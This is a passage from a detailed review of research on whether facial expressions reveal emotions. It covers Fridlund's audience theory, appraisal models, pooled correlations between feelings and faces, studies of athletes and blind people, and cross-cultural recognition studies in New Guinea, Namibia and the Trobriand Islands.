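The behavioural ecology view predicts that her scowl will depend on its audience. She should scowl more when the manager is looking at her than when he has turned to the screen, even if she is equally angry. If he presses on, she should also be more likely to object than someone who did not scowl. Crivelli and Fridlund describe a robotics project that took a similar approach. People taught a robot the names of objects while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers labelled each clip by whether the robot had succeeded or failed, not by the person's emotion, and the software learned to tell successes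 from failures as accurately as the average human observer.

### Faces that people make when alone

People also smile, scowl and cry when nobody else is there. In 1990 Ekman and two colleagues argued that these expressions contradict any theory that treats expressions solely as social signals. Fridlund answered that people who are physically alone may not be alone psychologically. They rehearse interviews, talk to someone who has just left the room, and scowl at pets, crashed computers and vending machines. In his view, a baby who cries in an empty room is calling for someone to come.

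In *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, Fridlund (1991) tested this explanation by showing people a pleasant videotape. Some watched with a friend, and others watched alone, believing either that a friend was watching the same tape in another room or that a friend nearby was doing something else. Electrodes on the face measured how much they smiled. Smiling increased with how social the viewing was, even among people who watched alone, but did not vary with the emotion that participants reported.

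In 1997, Ekman and Keltner dismissed studies in which solitary smiles varied with an imagined audience, because the studies had not separated Duchenne smiles from other smiles. Fridlund replied that this distinction could not explain the variation, since basic emotion theorists had themselves treated solitary expressions as genuine. Ekman also came to accept that some people follow display rules when alone. This would account for Fridlund's findings, but it weakens Ekman's interpretation of the experiment with Japanese and American film viewers, which assumed that the faces they made in private were free of display rules.

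Fridlund's explanation has a similar weakness. An imagined audience is as hard to observe as a display rule, and if the audience can be a vending machine or even oneself, a researcher could propose one for any expression a person makes alone. Fridlund avoided this problem in his experiment by deciding beforehand what participants would believe about their friends. Crivelli and Fridlund have also made testable predictions. They expect people's facial movements to be briefer and less varied when they address objects than when they address people, because objects don't respond.

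Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995), in *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation*, varied the social setting, the intensity of the material meant to evoke emotion, and the relationship between the participant and the audience. They concluded that both feelings and social circumstances affect how strongly people's faces move. This supports Fridlund's claim that audiences matter, but counts against the stronger claim that emotion adds little.

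The presence of others can also reduce facial movement. *Do facial movements express emotions or communicate motives?*, a 2005 review by Parkinson, found that whether other people's presence increased or reduced movement depended on the emotional material and on how the people knew each other. Display rules and social motives could both explain the reductions, but some of the increases were harder to explain as expressions of emotion. Fridlund doesn't deny that people have feelings, but he thinks it is pointless to ask whether emotion causes a display while psychologists can't agree on what an emotion is.

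### Emotions as stances towards other people

Brian Parkinson, a psychologist at Oxford, shares Fridlund's doubt that faces reveal private feelings, but he still explains facial expressions in terms of emotion. *Aligning Social Relations with Faces, Words, and Emotions* argues that an emotion is a stance towards someone or something, and that moving the face is part of taking that stance. Someone who gives a glaring scowl fixes their eyes on a target, with their body ready to push it aside. The scowl makes sense in a face-to-face quarrel, but is of little use to someone who becomes angry while reading about inequality. Parkinson therefore expects people to scowl in some cases of anger but not in others.

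On this account, where the colleague is looking matters a great deal. If she glares at the manager, she may be angry with him. If she glares at a spreadsheet, she may be struggling with the figures. Her expression also changes in response to the manager's. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes how people in conversation match, complement or counter one another's smiles, grimaces and glances. Software that analyses one cropped face would miss both the target of the scowl and the exchange in which it occurred.

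Gerben van Kleef, who studies how emotions influence other people, objected that faces can give observers direct access to feelings. He relied on the two-stage account of the wrinkled nose, in which wrinkling the nose first kept out contaminated air and later became a signal. Parkinson replied that the movement itself kept out the air, so the feeling of disgust adds nothing to the evolutionary explanation. This is a good argument about how the movement originated, but it leaves open how often people who wrinkle their noses today feel disgusted.

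Parkinson attributes the strong association between scowling and the word "anger" mainly to culture. English speakers learn a typical story about anger in which someone prepares to strike, and they can use a scowl as shorthand for it. For example, a colleague might scowl to show that she objects to a timetable.

### Appraisals that move the face one part at a time

Scherer's component process model is one of several appraisal theories, which explain emotions by how people evaluate events. It divides the scowl into separate movements, and each evaluation affects the face directly. Ekman's theory also begins with appraisal, but the appraisal starts a complete program for anger or fear.

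The evaluations occur in a fixed order and repeat as the situation changes. A person registers whether an event is new, pleasant and relevant, then what it means for her goals, then whether she can cope with it, and finally whether it fits her own standards and those of others. Each result adds to or changes the movements already on the face. Words such as "anger" and "fear" are labels for common combinations of results.

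In the meeting, the colleague might raise her brows when the manager announces an earlier deadline, because she did not expect it. She lowers them when she sees it clashes with another project. If she believes she can get the decision reversed, her lips tighten, completing the scowl. But if she is only working out how to fit the two projects together, her lowered brows may indicate an obstacle or mental effort without any anger. Brow-muscle activity also rose among hearing-aid users who were straining to follow speech, which is consistent with this explanation.

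Scherer and his colleagues tested the order of the evaluations in a 2015 study with a gambling task. They varied whether participants won or lost and how much power they had over the outcome, while electrodes recorded muscle activity in the brow, forehead and cheek. Winning or losing began to affect the muscles about 600 milliseconds after participants saw the result, and power about 800 milliseconds after. The model predicts this order, but the results for a further evaluation, whether anyone could control the outcome, were inconclusive. In an earlier study, Scherer and Heiner Ellgring coded the faces of 12 professional actors portraying 14 emotions. They found little evidence that each emotion had a complete, characteristic facial configuration, even though the actors were trying to convey the emotions.

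Barrett and Lida doubt that evaluations cause emotions. When the colleague says that the timetable is blocking her work, she may be describing what her anger is like rather than what caused it. The gambling study partly answers this objection, because the researchers changed the situation and observed the effect on the face. However, they manipulated wins and losses, so they could only infer that the participant's evaluation of the outcome led to the expression.

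Barrett and Lida also complain that most appraisal researchers have looked for a single pattern that identifies each emotion, although appraisal theories allow many patterns within one emotion. They acknowledge that some recent studies examine this variation. Inferring an evaluation from a facial movement is also a reverse inference, because a lowered brow, for example, could follow an obstacle, mental effort or something unfamiliar. The order and combination of movements may narrow the possibilities, but an observer would need video to see them.

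### The points in dispute

Barrett and Westlin (2021) propose comparing theories of emotion by how much variation they expect within an emotion and how much similarity they expect between emotions. The questions below cover these two points, as well as audiences, timing and what people do next.

- How often do people scowl when they are angry and have no reason to hide it? Basic emotion theorists expect most angry faces to share a common core. Barrett, Fridlund and Scherer expect scowls only in certain circumstances.
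- How often do people scowl when they are not angry? Basic emotion theorists expect this to be relatively uncommon, while Scherer expects lowered brows whenever people meet an obstacle.
- Is the average angry face the same in every culture and situation? The revised basic emotion theory implies that it is, and constructed emotion implies that it is not.
- Does a person's face change when the audience changes but the feeling does not? Fridlund expects it to, even if the audience is imaginary. Basic emotion theorists expect a change mainly when a display rule applies.
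- Do the movements in an expression start together or in sequence? Ekman's affect programs imply a coordinated response, and Scherer's model implies a sequence.
- Does a scowl tell an observer more about what a person feels or about what that person will do next? Basic emotion theorists expect it to indicate both, while Fridlund expects it to predict behaviour whether or not the person is angry.

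## Do people who feel an emotion make the predicted face?

Laboratory tests of whether angry people scowl and happy people smile go back to the psychologist Carney Landis, who pioneered them in 1924.

*Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) is a typical study. Thirty-one students at Hiroshima University each sat alone and watched film clips chosen to evoke amusement, disgust, sadness and surprise. After every clip they rated 16 emotions from 0 to 8, where 8 meant the strongest feeling of their lives. A camera in the screen filmed them secretly, and the researchers asked afterwards for permission to use the recordings. Two people who did not know the study's hypothesis picked the moment when each face reacted most clearly. The researchers then coded the faces with FACS and calculated which ratings went with which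 action units.

Self-reports help researchers catch some mistakes in such a study. The first ten students found a scene from *When Harry Met Sally* more embarrassing and confusing than amusing, so the researchers replaced it. A mismatch in timing is harder to fix. A clip can last almost three minutes, and the student's face moves throughout, but the student gives a single rating at the end. *Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling* (2025) reports that viewers' action units did not always match the pleasantness and arousal they described, and attributes the disagreement to this mismatch.

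Researchers can compare faces with feelings in several ways. If 50 people hear a joke, researchers can count how many smile. They can also check whether the people who report the most amusement smile the most, but some people smile at almost anything and others give everything a high rating, which makes the result harder to interpret. A better method is to tell each person many jokes and check whether they smile more at the ones they find funnier.

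### What the pooled studies found

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the results of many such studies for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. In studies that used FACS to look for the complete predicted expression, the average co-occurrence was .13, so roughly one person in eight made the full face. When they also counted partial expressions and other ways of measuring the face, the average rose to .23. By Barrett and colleagues' cut-offs, .23 is weak evidence of reliability, and .13 is too low even for that.

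A third analysis asked whether people who reported a stronger emotion also made a stronger version of the predicted face. The average correlation was .30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Disgust had the strongest link with its expression and surprise the weakest. The results varied considerably between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

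Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They pointed out that the association is up to one and a half times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects that earlier surveys had collected from research on personality and social behaviour.

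They also objected to the choice of studies. Durán and Fernández-Dols had left studies that followed the same person through many episodes out of their main analyses, and had not counted studies of amusement as studies of happiness. Witkower and his colleagues argue that the link between face and feeling would have looked stronger with these studies included. They are probably right, because both kinds of study tend to find closer links. Ekman's theory also treats amusement as a form of happiness, so a test of the theory should include it. But an average that includes many studies of amusement would be little evidence about anger or fear.

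Durán and Fernández-Dols replied to the comment, but most of the disagreement is about what "reliably" means, so more data would not settle it. Witkower and his colleagues ask whether a link exists and how it compares with other findings in psychology. A link of this size clearly exists. Durán and Fernández-Dols ask whether an emotion usually produces its predicted face, as Ekman's original theory implies it should when people have no reason to hide what they feel, and it usually doesn't. Barrett and colleagues had accepted both points in 2019, and Keltner and Cordaro had already put the correlation at about this level.

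### What a correlation of .30 means for one person

A correlation of .30 means that the strength of people's expressions accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in how strongly they say they feel. Suppose two people watch the same sad film, and one frowns more than the other. If both feelings and expressions follow a bell curve, the person who frowns more will also report more sadness about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

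If a viewer frowns more strongly than 84 per cent of the audience, the best estimate is that she is sadder than about 62 per cent of them. But the range with a 95 per cent chance of containing her true position runs from sadder than 6 per cent of the audience to sadder than 98 per cent. An observer who sees her frown therefore learns little about how sad she is.

The correlation may be weak partly because of random measurement error, since people rate their feelings inconsistently and coders miss movements. If such errors accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in each measure, the true correlation between feeling and movement would be about .43. Even then, if two viewers were compared, the one who frowned more would be the sadder only about 64 per cent of the time.

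The same correlation is much more useful for groups. If several hundred people watch each of two films, individual differences largely cancel out, and a researcher can tell from the average frown which film was sadder. Social psychologists usually study averages, so comparing the correlation with other effects in their field is a fair way to judge whether the link matters to science, though a poor way to judge whether an observer can tell what one person feels. That also depends on how often people make the same face in other states, which a correlation between how sad people feel and how much they frown doesn't measure.

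### Amusement and the other emotions

An average across six emotions also hides large differences between them. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) reviewed laboratory experiments one emotion at a time in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, and found a close link between feeling and face only for amusement. The table gives some of their figures. The last column is the correlation between feeling and face across many episodes in the same person, which they consider the most informative measure.

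| Emotion | People who made the predicted movements | Correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | After a joke, 57% smiled and 23% made a Duchenne smile | .56 to .73 |
| Other positive emotions | No figures | .04 to .36 |
| Surprise | 0 to 8% made the full expression | .46 in one study |
| Disgust | Up to 37% of children wrinkled the nose or raised the upper lip at foul smells | .04 to .35 |
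| Sadness | No figures | .10 to .40, and .74 in one study |
| Anger | 4% of pupils whom another child cheated in a game | .19 in one study |
| Fear | None made the full expression during a frightening film, and 18% made part of it | .06 to .11 |

Smiles are fairly informative about amusement because the two are highly correlated within a person. With a correlation of .70, if someone hears two jokes, the one that makes them smile more is also the one they find funnier about three times out of four. The full Duchenne smile was uncommon even after jokes, but everyone made one in an experiment where the experimenter clowned around.

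The high figure for sadness is uncertain because the film showed a woman crying, so viewers may have copied her face, and because the researchers relied on observers' ratings of sadness, which a lowered head could have influenced. Some other studies of sadness and of positive emotions recorded only how pleasant or unpleasant people found a picture or a sound, so they did not test a specific emotion.

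The results for surprise are a particular problem for Ekman's theory, because surprise is easy to produce in a laboratory and people rarely have much reason to hide it. In one experiment, participants opened the door to leave and found themselves in a strange new room. Only 21 to 33 per cent showed any single component of the predicted face, such as raised brows or widened eyes. In another experiment, up to half of product testers raised their eyebrows when they learned they would receive a free book or found that a promised spoon was missing. Reisenzein and colleagues suspect that some of those who did so were deliberately showing appreciation or dismay.

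The lowered brow (AU 4) was the most common of the predicted movements in sadness, anger and fear. It was also the most common reaction to disgusting things in one set of experiments, although it is not part of the usual expression of disgust. Reisenzein and colleagues, like Scherer, think it may accompany something that many negative emotions share, such as an unpleasant feeling, a blocked goal or mental effort.

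### Weak feelings and hidden ones

Basic emotion theorists can attribute these low figures to weak emotions or to display rules. Reisenzein and colleagues accept that weakness explains some cases but doubt that it explains most, since even moderate amusement makes people smile. If feelings were producing movements too slight to see, electrodes should detect them, but studies using electrodes usually found weaker links than studies that coded visible movement, though the electrodes may also have recorded other muscle activity. The best evidence comes from direct tests, which found that stronger surprise and sadness were not more closely linked to the predicted expressions, while stronger amusement was. The question remains open for anger and fear because experimenters cannot ethically make volunteers believe, for example, that they are about to die.

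Concealment is not a good general explanation either. If people hid their feelings from others, their faces should move more when they are alone. But people smiled more at funny material when a friend was there, and company made no difference to expressions of surprise. For disgust and sadness, company increased expressions in some experiments and reduced them in others. Except for amusement, the link between emotion and expression was usually weak even when participants were alone.

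The theory therefore needs another condition, besides a strong feeling and a lack of restraint, that must be met before the face moves. Researchers have looked for one in the case of surprise, using events that were new, long, complicated, important to the person's goals, or too large to take in at a glance, but none of these brought out the expected face. Reisenzein and colleagues found that several rival theories explain some of the results better than Ekman's does, but that none explains the whole pattern. They also suggest that amusement may be the exception because most humour is social, even when someone enjoys it alone.

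### Bowlers, medallists and judo fighters

Outside the laboratory, researchers can study people who have strong feelings for obvious reasons. Several studies compared how much people smiled when they were interacting with others and when they weren't. A bowler who makes a strike, for example, first watches the pins fall and then turns to her friends. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols summarise the results in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, and the table shows them. The figures for medallists are the share of time they spent smiling, and the figures for everyone else are the chance of seeing a smile.

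| People observed | Interacting | Not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers after a strike, 1979 | 42% | 4% |
| Ice hockey fans, 1979 | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians on a sunny day, 1979 | 62% | 12% |
| Olympic gold medallists at the award ceremony, 1995 | Up to 76% | 10% behind the podium, 3% during the anthem |
| Bowlers after a strike, 2003 | 78% | 9% |
| Football fans after a goal, 2003 | 70% | 7% |

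The study of medallists is the most useful because the researchers asked some of the athletes how they had felt. These athletes reported similar happiness throughout the ceremony but smiled mainly when they were interacting with other people. Display rules could explain solemn faces during the anthem, but not why athletes hardly smiled while they waited behind the podium.

David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham challenged these findings in 2006. Willingham, a professional photographer, had taken 2,735 pictures of judo fighters at the 2004 Athens Olympics, and the two men analysed 190 of them. Of 40 fighters who had just won a gold or bronze medal match, 29 showed a Duchenne smile. Matsumoto and Willingham argued that the first expression after a match comes too soon for the audience to influence it.

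Crivelli and colleagues replied that a sports photographer does not take pictures at random moments. So they filmed 55 winning judo fighters at the 2010 Spanish under-23 championship and coded every frame for seven seconds after each match. Thirteen fighters smiled. Eight of those, or 15 per cent of all 55, made a Duchenne smile, always while gesturing to the audience. In a second study, of fighters who had won instantly in major international competitions, 21 per cent made a Duchenne smile.

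Winning did not guarantee a smile, but the Spanish study doesn't show that happiness is irrelevant. Winners of gold or bronze medals made seven of the eight Duchenne smiles, although more than half of the 55 fighters had won only a preliminary match. The most common movements were an open mouth and a lowered head, as one would expect of a person who has just stopped fighting, and exhaustion may have limited other expressions. Only 20 medallists gave self-reports, up to half an hour later. Happiness may make a winner both wave and smile, in which case the gesture would not cause the smile. Fridlund's videotape experiment is better evidence that an audience matters.

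### Athletes blind from birth

People blind from birth can't have copied anyone's facial expressions, and Ekman considered them the crucial test. *Spontaneous facial expressions of emotion of congenitally and noncongenitally blind individuals* (Matsumoto and Willingham, 2009) compared sighted athletes at the Olympics with judo athletes at the 2004 Paralympics, some blind from birth and others who had lost their sight later. The three groups did not differ in the individual facial movements they made. Humintell, a company that Matsumoto directs, reports in *Facial Expressions are Innate, not Learned* that the researchers took more than 4,800 photographs and that the athletes came from 23 countries.

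Matsumoto said in a San Francisco State University news release that losing athletes pushed up the lower lip, as if to control their faces, and that many made social smiles. Since athletes blind from birth could not have learned this by watching others, he suggested that people may have evolved a way to restrain negative emotions as well as show them.

Blind athletes could, however, have learned facial expressions without seeing them. Scientific American's *blind athletes provide clues about the nature of our emotions* notes that family and friends might have encouraged suitable expressions with words, though they could hardly have encouraged a movement that a child never made. *Emotional "expressions" in congenitally blind individuals*, on the website How Emotions Are Made, gives Barrett's objection that athletes use their knowledge of emotion when they move their faces, and cites the medallists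 who smiled only when others were watching.

The wider research on blindness suggests that both inheritance and learning matter. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Valente, Theurel and Gentaz, 2017) reviewed 21 studies. In 17 of them, the spontaneous expressions of blind and sighted people followed the same pattern, with some differences in strength and control. Eight studies asked blind people to pose expressions on request, which they found difficult. So people probably don't need to see faces in order to smile or grimace, but they do seem to need it to learn what a posed expression should look like. This is good evidence about where expressions come from, but much weaker evidence about how closely they follow feelings, since someone who has just lost a final can give a social smile without being happy.

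### Thousands of faces on webcams

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) is a far larger study than any of these. About 1,400 people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched 2,185 short videos, including births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. They made 45,231 recordings of themselves with their own webcams and described their feelings by choosing from 34 emotions or by rating pleasantness and arousal. Human raters and a neural network then labelled the emotions each face appeared to show, and the researchers used these labels to predict the reported feelings.

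Predictions based on a recording of one viewer's face correlated with the average feeling a video produced at .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. When the same faces were averaged across many viewers, the correlation rose to nearly .70 in the United States and nearly .80 in Japan. Averaging reduces the large differences between individual reactions, leaving a response that depends mostly on the video.

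These numbers are about the average viewer's feelings. Cowen and colleagues also found that a person's face predicted that person's reports better than other people's faces did, so a face carries information about the individual. But they could not say how accurate such predictions can be, because they did not know how consistently the participants rated themselves.

The study gives the revised basic emotion theory some of its best support. The associations between feelings and facial movements were very similar in the United States and Japan, with a correlation of .84. Expressions differed mainly in strength, and those of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60 per cent more pronounced in North America and Europe. A program trained on American faces could not predict Japanese feelings (a correlation of .01) until the researchers adjusted for the strength of expressions in each country,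 which raised the correlation to .67. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review of 15 studies of spontaneous expression, reports a similar pattern, in which happiness, sadness and fear looked much alike across cultures but people differed in how strongly and how often they showed them.

The correlations are probably higher than they would be for people who were not trying to show anything. Participants in the pilot tests said that they had suppressed their reactions, so the researchers told later participants to use their faces expressively and to react in a way that others would understand. People who follow this instruction are partly communicating on purpose and will tend to use expressions that others recognise. Another reason for caution is that Cowen's company, Hume AI, has a commercial interest in the subject.

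Participants reported 21 kinds of emotional experience, but the researchers could distinguish only 12 by facial expression, even using averages. Sadness and anger shared one pattern, fear and anxiety another, and joy and relief a third.

### Newer studies and the one that is missing

In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to everyday emotion. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and describe events in which they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then chose the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. Software coded 25 action units, but the researchers used only the 10 on which it agreed well enough with a human coder.

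Eight of the emotions, including amusement and elation, had smiling as a distinctive feature. Nine had other distinctive movements, such as a raised chin for determination, and five, including awe and admiration, had none. The differences were small. People raised their chins in 74 per cent of the clips about determination, only 4 per cent more often than in the clips as a whole. Amusement again stood out, with a smile in 89 per cent of clips. The clips should overstate the link in ordinary conversation, because the participants picked their most expressive moments.

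*The portrait of Dorian Gray*, a 2025 study that combined three-dimensional motion tracking with FACS, suggests why comparisons within one person tend to work better. Each person's spontaneous smile of happiness moved in much the same characteristic way however the researchers evoked it. An observer who knows someone's usual smile may therefore learn more from a change in it than a stranger would.

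Studies of faces outside the laboratory often lack a record of what people felt. *Event-Level Emotion Recognition in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis* (2026) reports mostly neutral faces during outdoor activity, with little fear, anger or disgust. It also notes that climbers under strain may make "concentration faces", which software labels as neutral or mildly negative. A climber labeled neutral could therefore be calm, or frightened and concentrating. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) did collect self-reports as well as automated face measurements, but it declined to infer feelings from faces and treated facial movement only as something that people in a conversation see.

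The field still lacks a study that records the same people's faces and feelings many times in ordinary life. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (2026) shows how part of it could work. Students at the University of Texas answered short questions about their feelings on their phones three times a day for three weeks, and recorded a little speech each time. A version for faces would need a camera already running when the question arrived, because people who have to switch one on will compose themselves first.

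Each camp would also have to state its predictions before seeing the recordings. The researchers would note who else was present and ask participants beforehand which feelings they hide and from whom. Coders who did not know what participants had reported feeling would then describe the faces, and the researchers would compare the faces people made when they reported anger at home, at work and with strangers.

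Reisenzein and colleagues propose that researchers next look in everyday life for situations in which most people do make the complete predicted face. Researchers could then recreate those situations in the laboratory and change one feature at a time to find out what produces the face.

Such a study would still depend on self-report, because there is no independent marker of what people feel, and many people would refuse to let a camera follow them around. But it would not have to be enormous. If volunteers felt strong anger about once a week, 200 of them in each country would supply about 800 angry episodes per country in a month. That is far more than researchers would need to tell whether people scowl in 20 per cent of episodes or 70 per cent.

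## Do people everywhere read the same emotions in the same faces?

Observers can agree about a face and still be wrong about what the person feels. Twenty colleagues might all call a scowling woman angry when she is not. But if evolution shaped expressions as signals, as basic emotion theory holds, people everywhere should understand them. Finding that some societies read the same faces quite differently would therefore be strong evidence against the theory. Agreement across societies is weaker evidence for it, because people in many countries could share a mistaken belief about scowls.

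### Photographs in 21 countries and stories in New Guinea

In most cross-cultural studies of faces, researchers show people photographs and ask them to choose a word for each from a list of six to ten emotions in their own language. In the 1960s Ekman used pictures of actors posed by Silvan Tomkins and kept those that had the muscle movements he expected for each emotion. Izard kept the pictures on which American students agreed.

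Ekman later combined results from his own group and five others, covering 21 countries. In all 21, most people chose the predicted word for the happy, sad and disgusted faces. A majority did so for surprise in 20 countries, fear in 19 and anger in 18. No country had a majority that chose an emotion other than the predicted one.

These people could all have learned the expressions from the same films and magazines, so in 1967 Ekman went to the South Fore of Papua New Guinea. The South Fore had never seen a photograph or a film, and most had seen few outsiders or none. In the first published results, which Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces, they matched faces to emotion words, with mixed success. Among Fore who answered in their own language, 82 per cent called the smiling face happy, but 56 per cent called the sad face angry and 45 per cent called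 the surprised face afraid.

Ekman and Friesen then switched to a procedure that an earlier psychologist had used with children too young to read. A translator told a short story, and the listener pointed to the photograph that fitted it. They based the stories on themes the Fore had suggested when they looked at the pictures. In the sadness story, a man's child has died. In the fear story, a man is alone in the village without a weapon, and a wild pig is standing in his doorway.

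Adults chose among three photographs and children between two, so guessing would succeed 33 per cent of the time for adults and 50 per cent for children. The table shows the share who chose the predicted face. Most of the figures are ranges because the researchers varied the photographs shown with it.

| Story | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 86–100% | 87–100% |
| Anger | 82–87% | 90% |
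| Sadness | 69–87% | 76–89% |
| Disgust | 77–89% | 78–95% |
| Surprise | 65–71% | 95–100% |
| Fear, with no surprised face to choose | 64–87% | 88–100% |
| Fear, with a surprised face to choose | 28–52% | Not tested |

Adults had trouble only with fear and surprise, mostly mistaking fear for surprise. Many pointed to the surprised face when they heard the fear story, about a pig. For the surprise story, 71 per cent chose the surprised face, even though a frightened one was among the choices. Ekman also videotaped some of the Fore showing how their own faces would look in the stories. American students who saw the tapes recognised the other emotions, but they too confused fear with surprise.

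Many researchers took these results as proof that six emotions have universal signals. Others suspected that the experimenters or their translators had steered the answers. E. Richard Sorenson, who filmed on Ekman's first expedition, later described how a translator's conversation with a participant could do this. Ekman replied that Sorenson had not seen the later study, which included precautions against it.

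The anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch thought Ekman was wrong, but they got results nearly identical to his with the Dani of West Irian, whose language lacks words for some of the six emotions. Heider had worked with the Dani for years and had learned Ekman's procedure in order to refute him. This makes it unlikely that Ekman's expectations produced the Fore results. But because Heider and Rosch used the same procedure, their study couldn't reveal a fault in it.

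### What a short list of answers can do

Russell argued in 1994 that the procedure was at fault. Observers could choose only from the answers the researchers offered, and most of the faces were posed. Many participants were also college students, whose textbooks may have taught them the expected answers.

A viewer may be able to tell that a scowling face looks unpleasant and agitated without knowing which emotion it shows. If she must choose from "happy", "sad", "calm" and "angry", she will pick "angry". Other viewers like her will do the same, and the researcher will record 100 per cent agreement. If the choices are "happy", "surprised", "afraid", "angry", "disgusted" and "sad", three of them ("afraid", "angry" and "disgusted") fit an unpleasant, agitated face. Viewers like her would then choose "angry" about 33 per cent of the time, twice the 17 per cent expected from random guessing.

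Russell also showed that a list of emotion words can produce agreement on an unexpected answer. Most viewers of a scowling face could settle on contempt, disgust or frustration, depending on the words available.

The Fore procedure had a version of this problem, because a listener who heard the happiness story usually had to find the only pleasant face of the three. But this doesn't explain all the results. When adults heard the anger story and chose among angry, frightened and sad faces, 87 per cent picked the angry face, although frightened faces also look unpleasant and agitated. Likewise, 64 per cent picked the frightened face over an angry one and a disgusted one, about twice the chance rate.

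Ekman gave two replies to the objection about lists. One was that people would have disagreed about which word to choose if emotion words had no more to do with faces than nonsense syllables do. That is true, but the imaginary viewer shows that people can also agree when they perceive something much vaguer than anger.

Ekman also replied that people often choose similar words for an expression when nobody gives them a list. Izard had found this in Britain, France, Greece and the United States, and other researchers had found it in Malaysia. Russell's own group asked Canadians, Greeks and Japanese to describe photographs of six expressions in any words they liked. In 17 of the 18 combinations of country and expression, the most frequent answer was the predicted emotion. The exception was the frightened face, which the Japanese most often called surprised. Ekman admitted that Izard and the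 Malaysian researchers said little about how they had sorted the free answers into categories, a step that can create agreement.

In *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion*, Frank and Stennett (2001) added "none of these terms are correct" to the list of emotion words participants chose from. Agreement on the predicted words stayed above chance, and the artificial agreement on wrong ones disappeared. Some of the agreement in earlier studies was therefore real, at least among people familiar with such lists.

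The anthropologist Margaret Mead had earlier objected to the use of posed faces. Ekman thought people could hardly interpret posed expressions they had never seen in real life. He and Friesen also reused the recordings from their experiment with American and Japanese students, and asked observers in both countries to guess whether each student had been watching a stressful film or a dull travelogue. The answers were almost the same whichever country the student came from. But the observers only had to tell distress from its absence. Ekman pointed out that the result would have been the same if all the Americans had looked sad and all the Japanese disgusted.

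By 1995 Russell accepted that people everywhere can infer something from faces, and he rated universality at "greater than 0% and less than 100%". Ekman thought a single scale was the wrong way to describe a mixture of universal and cultural features. Izard held that recognition comes before language, and that words only report what a person has already perceived. If so, people should be able to group faces by emotion without hearing any emotion words.

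### Sorting faces in Namibia

In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) tested this with the Himba, herders in north-western Namibia who have little contact with outsiders. Each participant received 36 photographs, in which six African American men and women each posed a happy, sad, angry, frightened, disgusted and neutral face. Half the participants sorted the photographs into as many piles as they liked, so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The other half did the same after hearing words for the six expressions in their own language, and heard the words again after every six photographs. The analysis covered 54 Himba and 67 visitors to the Boston Museum of Science.

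Without the words, the Americans' piles broadly matched the expected emotions and the Himba's did not. With the words, both groups came closer to the expected piles, but the groups still differed greatly. When the researchers asked what was in each pile, the Americans used an average of 4.45 specific emotion words, such as "sadness", and the Himba used 0.81.

The task was probably less familiar to the Himba, some of whom first sorted the photographs by who was in them and needed a second explanation. But both Himba groups did the same task with the same cards, so unfamiliarity can't explain why the words made a difference. Gendron and colleagues think that the words called up concepts people need to see emotions in faces. The words may also have helped in a simpler way, by showing participants how many piles the researchers wanted and what belonged in them.

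Ekman and Keltner replied to Barrett, who worked on the Himba study, on the Paul Ekman Group's website. They distinguished faces selected according to theory from other faces, and accepted that her evidence might be sound for faces outside their own set. Gendron and colleagues' photographs were not arbitrary, since they had checked them with online raters, who mostly gave the expected answers. Still, checking photographs by viewers' agreement is closer to Izard's method of choosing them than to Ekman's. Ekman and Keltner also cited a study in which people in rural India and the United States described faces freely and gave similar interpretations.

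### The gasping face in the Trobriand Islands

Carlos Crivelli, a psychologist, and Sergio Jarillo, an anthropologist, learned Kilivila, the language of the Trobriand Islands off Papua New Guinea, so that they could work without translators. Crivelli spent seven months there and Jarillo 21. In *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, they and their colleagues showed 68 Trobriand children and adolescents six photographs of faces, one of them neutral, and asked them to touch the person who felt a particular emotion. They gave the same task to 113 children in Madrid. A child who guessed would be right 17 per cent of the time.

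| Emotion named | Predicted face | Trobriand Islands | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Smile | 58% | 100% |
| Sadness | Pout | 46% | 98% |
| Fear | Gasp | 31% | 93% |
| Disgust | Wrinkled nose | 25% | 83% |
| Anger | Scowl | 7% | 91% |

Each child was asked about only one emotion, so every Trobriand figure rests on 13 to 15 children and is imprecise, but the gap between the two places is far too large to be due to chance. In earlier studies, people typically matched smiles to happiness 88 per cent of the time. Part of the gap between that figure and the Trobriand result for happiness may come from the neutral face, which the earlier studies did not offer and which drew nearly a quarter of the Trobriand answers for happiness.

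Crivelli and colleagues found that pleasantness and arousal accounted for almost all of the pattern in the Trobriand answers. One would expect this from viewers who see that a face is unpleasant and agitated but don't connect it with one specific emotion. On Matemo Island in Mozambique, 36 children matched smiles to happiness 56 per cent of the time and the other faces to their predicted emotions 22 to 53 per cent of the time. Some of the children saw video clips instead of photographs.

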